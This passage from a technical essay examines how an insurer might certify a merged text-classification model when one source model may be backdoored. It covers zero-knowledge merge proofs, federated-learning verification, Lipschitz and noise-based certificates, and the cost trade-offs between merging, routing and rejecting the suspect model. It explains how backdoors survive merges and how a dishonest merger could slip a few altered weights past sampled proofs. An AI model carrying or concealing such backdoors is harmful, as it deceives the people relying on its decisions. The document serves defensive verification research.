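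The training proof may use a different kind of commitment. Sun and colleagues use Pedersen commitments in zkDL, but Akgül and colleagues identify the final weights by a hash. The hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts, so the developer would also have to prove that the hash and a Pedersen commitment refer to the same weights. That could take more computation than proving the merge, because hashing takes many operations per weight and averaging takes very few.

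### Rounding

Models store weights as floating-point numbers, which take a lot of computation to handle inside a proof. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by a power of two, 2²³ in its tests, and rounds the result to an integer. Adding these integers is exact as long as no sum exceeds the scheme's number range and wraps around. A merge of two models stays far below that limit.

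Division causes more trouble, because 58 and 22 are not multiples of 4. The simplest solution is to leave the sum alone and publish the denominator. Otherwise, the insurer can prove that each rounded value z is within half a unit of the exact quotient S/4:

−4 ≤ 2(4z − S) ≤ 4

For S = 58, the middle expression is −4 when z = 14 and 4 when z = 15, so both values pass. When z = 16, it is 12, which fails. Lesaignoux and colleagues need this check for every weight because they hide how many models they averaged. An insurer whose coefficients are public can skip it.

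The insurer should then deploy the weights that the committed integers represent. Rounding them again to a smaller format would create a different model that the commitment does not cover. In *martFL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that rounding for the proof changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on four tasks. Rounding could affect a backdoor close to its threshold more than it affects accuracy, so the insurer should test the rounded version.

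### Why TIES needs a larger proof

The regulator can work on whole rows because a fixed average treats all weights alike, but TIES treats each weight according to its value. For the second weight in the example, the task vectors have entries of 0.8 and −0.2. The insurer would have to prove whether each entry is large enough to be kept after trimming, which depends on its rank among all the entries in its task vector. It would then have to prove the two signs, that the positive total is larger, and that the merge used only the positive entry.

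These steps compare numbers, and adding commitments together does not help prove comparisons. A common method is to commit to the binary digits of each number, as training proofs do for ReLU. With one comparison per entry and 24 digits per comparison, two models with 7 billion weights each would need 336 billion digits, although lookup tables can reduce the work. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided sorting and medians for the same reason. Plain averaging was already the sensible default for an unequal merge, and it is also much easier to prove.

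### The nearest working systems

No published system appears to prove a merge of two finished models. The closest examples come from federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the copies. Participants who do not trust the server want proof that it combined the copies they sent.

Li, Liu and colleagues designed martFL for a marketplace where a buyer pays for model updates in proportion to the coefficients it gives them in a weighted sum. The buyer commits to the coefficients before it can read the updates, and later proves that the new model equals the old one plus the weighted sum of the updates. The proof does not cover how the buyer chose the coefficients, and it checks only a random sample of the model's parameters so that the work of proving does not depend on the model's size.

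Sampling is reasonable when the aim is fair payment, but a backdoor may require changing only a few weights. Suppose a dishonest merger changed just the embedding of one trigger word in BERT, which is 768 of about 110 million weights. A sample of 10,000 weights would miss all 768 about 93% of the time. martFL also relies on a trusted party to generate the keys for its proofs, and its tests used models with at most about 3 million weights.

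The system that Lesaignoux and colleagues published in September 2026 covers every weight. Each participant publishes a separate Pedersen commitment to each weight in its update. The server measures how similar each update is to the average, excludes those below a threshold, averages the rest, and proves all three steps without revealing which updates it excluded. At the sizes tested, the proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size and took minutes to generate and check. Separate commitments would be impractical for a large model, because at about 29 bytes each, they would take up 200 gigabytes for 7 billion weights.

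The insurer could reuse the averaging proof but not the filter. The system first scales all updates to the same length, and two vectors of equal length are always equally similar to their average. The filter therefore cannot identify an outlier when there are only two models.

### A sample certificate

The certificate for a merged model should list four statements separately, because each has its own evidence and can be false while the others are true. The details here are invented.

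1. **The proved model's training.** Fine-tuning the public checkpoint with hash A on the committed dataset D gives the weights in commitment C_P, within the stated tolerance. The developer used the settings in manifest M and a random seed that the insurer supplied after the developer had committed to D. The proof does not cover the checkpoint's own training or the contents of D.

2. **The suspect model's identity.** Commitment C_S contains the weights in the file with hash B, which the insurer downloaded from a public hub on 2 November 2026. Nobody has verified how its publisher trained it.

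3. **The merge calculation.** Commitment C_M contains one part of the weights in C_S and three parts of those in C_P, with a public denominator of 4. The insurer registered these coefficients on 9 November 2026, before the auditor chose the test letters.

4. **The test results.** The auditor chose 3,000 letters after receiving C_M, and the merged model classified 88% of them correctly. Adding the phrase T to 300 letters that the model had correctly marked "investigate" changed none of the decisions. The tests do not cover other triggers.

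Anyone can check the second statement without a cryptographic proof, because the file is public and the insurer can reveal the random number used to create C_S. The certificate should not include the claim "free of backdoors", because the four statements together do not imply it.

### Tying the tests to the merged weights

The fourth statement is worthless if the insurer tested a different model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes one solution, in which a provider publishes test results with a proof that contains a hash of the model's weights. The provider can later attach a similar proof to an individual answer, so that a user can check that the tested model produced it.

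zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, also fixes the order of events. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and an acceptable range of scores. The model's owner commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The owner runs the model and proves the score. This prevents the owner from tuning the model to the test. If the commitment is the C_M that the regulator computed from the merge, the score belongs to the merged weights. Despite the "PoT" in its name, which stands for proof of training, the system does not prove any training, so it cannot replace the first statement.

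Liang and colleagues allow different scoring rules, such as the average error on labelled examples. An ASR would need a rule that counts decisions, which adds at least one comparison per letter.

Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on artificial data with the dimensions of real models, and estimated some of the times by interpolation. For one text of 512 tokens, the times added up to 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took under half a second. They did not report a complete proof or a safety test for a trained model. At the rates for the smaller models, 3,000 letters would take 34 to 49 hours, plus the time to commit to the intermediate results for each letter.

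### Whether the merged model inherits any assurance

The clean model's proof still holds for that model, but it does not limit what the suspect model contributes to the merge. Even ordinary good behaviour does not carry over automatically. *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (2025) proves that for any merge rule that uses no data, such as averaging, and any two different models, there are two datasets such that each model does almost perfectly on its own dataset but the merged model does badly on both combined. This rules out a guarantee that covers every merge, but the theorem relies on simple models and specially constructed data, so it does not predict what will happen when two related language models are merged.

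The insurer could try to get a guarantee for its own two models from the distance between their weights. The merged weights differ from the proved ones by

θ_merged − θ_proved = a(θ_suspect − θ_proved)

Let D be the largest difference in any single weight between the suspect and proved models, and let K be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the scores change by at most K times the largest change in a weight. Merging can then change the margin on a letter by at most K × a × D. A backdoor could not change the decision if this product were smaller than the proved model's margin in favour of "investigate".

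The insurer would need that margin for every letter with every possible trigger, and a training proof does not provide it. For an inherent trigger the margin may even be negative. The insurer would also need K, which is usually enormous. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, give a known formula for plain networks:

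K = (N|x| + 1) × N × L² × R^(L−1)

Here N is the number of units in the widest layer, |x| is the largest input value, L is the number of layers, and R is the upper limit on the size of the weight matrices. For 10 layers of 1,000 units, with inputs up to 1 and R = 2, K is about 51 billion. If no weight differs by more than 0.001 between the two models, a coefficient of 0.25 gives a limit of about 13 million points. To protect a margin of 4 points, the insurer would need a coefficient below one ten-millionth.

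Gonon and colleagues prove a tighter bound by comparing the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The bound applies to many modern image networks but not to attention, which language models depend on, and it requires each weight to have the same sign in both models. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes bounds that hold within a limited range of inputs and grow with the length of the text.

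Researchers can enforce a bound by changing the architecture and training, but the model becomes less accurate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 145 million parameters and kept its Lipschitz constant below 10. It predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. These bounds limit the effect of changing the input, which is related to the effect of changing the weights because a change to an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers.

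Such bounds describe a worst case that a network may never approach. The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ had no internal value above 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Still, a certificate has to cover the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, found no transformer with certified resistance to input changes comparable to that of convolutional image networks.

### A certified defence that adds noise

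*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a certificate against backdoors in federated learning. In each training round, the server combines the participants' updates, shrinks the weights if their overall size exceeds a limit, and adds random noise. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their answers on each input. If the vote is decisive enough, the certificate guarantees the same answer as if the attackers had trained on clean data.

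The guarantee holds only if the attack happens in a single round and the trigger pattern is smaller than a calculated limit. That limit depends on the number of attackers, their share of poisoned data and how much they enlarge their updates. The server and participants must otherwise follow the protocol, and the training error must be a smooth, convex function of the weights, a condition deep networks don't meet. Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression on loan records and handwritten characters, and found that adding more noise extended the guarantee to larger triggers but reduced accuracy.

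One step in their argument does not need convexity, so it could apply to a merge. Suppose the insurer adds noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in many copies of the merged model. If shares p_A and p_B of the copies vote for the top two labels, noisy copies of the proved model would choose the same label as long as

‖θ_merged − θ_proved‖ ≤ σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²))

The left-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. With σ = 0.01, the noise level Xie and colleagues used for voting, and a 90% to 10% vote, the limit is about 0.010. The adapters in the LoBAM experiments were 4 to 8 units from their pre-trained model. If the insurer's models are 4 units apart, the largest coefficient it can certify is 0.0025. Certifying a coefficient of 0.25 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1 on every weight, which would almost certainly ruin the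 model.

Better mathematics would not completely solve this problem. On the letters it covers, the certificate guarantees that the noisy merged model gives the same answer as the noisy proved model, so the suspect model has not improved those decisions either. Such a certificate cannot cover the letters where the suspect model does help. To keep the skill and exclude the backdoor, a guarantee would have to distinguish between the two, and a distance between weights cannot do that.

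### Three broken links

If the public checkpoint already had a backdoor when both developers downloaded it, all four statements could still be true: the fine-tuning proof is valid, the file is the right one, the merge is correct, and the tests found nothing because nobody knew the trigger. The merge would leave the whole backdoor in place, since both models inherited it. The certificate therefore has to name the checkpoint's publisher as someone the insurer trusts.

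The first statement also remains true if the committed training data contains poisoned letters, but the backdoor is then in the model with the larger coefficient. At a = 0.25, the proved model has a coefficient of 0.75, so a backdoor vector of 0.8 in it contributes 0.6 to the merge. The insurer has given the smaller coefficient to the wrong model. The certificate should call this model "proved", and should call it "clean" only if there is separate evidence about the data.

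The third broken link is a coefficient that the insurer chose after seeing the final test results. This makes the confidence limit invalid, though the merge calculation is still correct. A merge with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-letter test. An insurer that tried ten such merges on separate sets of letters would have a 40% chance of at least one pass. Using the same letters for all ten would usually lower that chance, but the stated 95% confidence would still be wrong.

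In their DiffSafeMerge experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the intended coefficients before applying the defence. The insurer can run its sweep on one set of letters, commit to the result, and then let the auditor choose new letters. The insurer could still commit to ten merged models, have each one audited, and show the regulator only the one that passed, so the auditor should record every attempt in a log that nobody can edit, like the append-only bulletin board that Lesaignoux and colleagues use for their commitments.

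### Four choices for the insurer

The insurer could use the proved model alone, merge the two models, fine-tune the suspect model and prove the extra training, or reject the suspect model and improve the proved one. The accuracy figures continue the earlier example, in which the suspect model classifies 94% of letters correctly and the proved model 86%.

| Choice | Likely accuracy | What the insurer can certify | Main remaining risk |
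|---|---|---|---|
| Proved model alone | 86% | Its training and test results | Poisoned data, a backdoored checkpoint or an inherent trigger |
| Merge with a = 0.25 | 88% | All four statements | The same risks, plus a suspect backdoor that survives the merge |
| Proved fine-tuning of the suspect | About 94% | The extra training and the test results | The suspect's backdoor at close to full strength |
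| Reject the suspect and improve the proved model | Above 86% if the extra training works | Longer training and new test results | The same risks as the proved model alone, plus the cost and delay |

Using the proved model alone is the safest choice available now, but the model may still have an inherent trigger of the kind Pawlak and colleagues describe.

A proof that the suspect model was fine-tuned correctly would not show whether the fine-tuning had weakened a backdoor. *VeriLoRA* (2025) would let the insurer prove that it carried out each fine-tuning step correctly, and the chain that Akgül and colleagues describe can start from any public file, including the suspect one. The proof would then cover only what happened after any backdoor was inserted. In the Fine-mixing experiments, fine-tuning on a few clean sentences left every backdoor at full strength, though more training data might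 weaken them.

Merging lies between the two, and a repair can improve it. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports that its repair reduced the average ASR from 80% to 7% in a test with two backdoored models in one merge. But 7% may still be enough for a fraudster who can send many letters.

A simple alternative to merging is for the insurer to send a random quarter of its letters to the suspect model and the rest to the proved one. Accuracy would be the same 88%. A backdoor that always worked on the suspect model would succeed on about a quarter of the triggered letters, in addition to the proved model's own mistakes. Merging is worth the trouble only if it does better than this. In Arora and colleagues' tests, a merge with a coefficient of one quarter easily beat random routing when the trigger was rare words or a fixed sentence. The result for synonym triggers was less clear, because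 much of the ASR was ordinary error. Random routing would have been much safer against the strengthened attacks on image models, which always succeeded at a coefficient of 0.2.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 letters a year and an ordinary mistake costs $50. Two extra percentage points of accuracy then save $100,000 a year. If a fraudster could get 400 false claims of $5,000 through before anyone noticed, the loss would be $2 million, and the expected loss would exceed the savings once the yearly chance of such a fraud rose above 5%. The insurer has no reliable way to estimate that chance, but it can limit the damage. If a person reviews every claim above $500, the same 400 letters cost at most $200,000 and the break-even chance rises to 50%, not counting the cost of the reviews. If the insurer cannot limit the loss this way, rejecting the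 suspect model is the better choice. DiffSafeMerge's rules do not allow a defender to exclude a model merely because it looks suspicious, but the insurer can do so.
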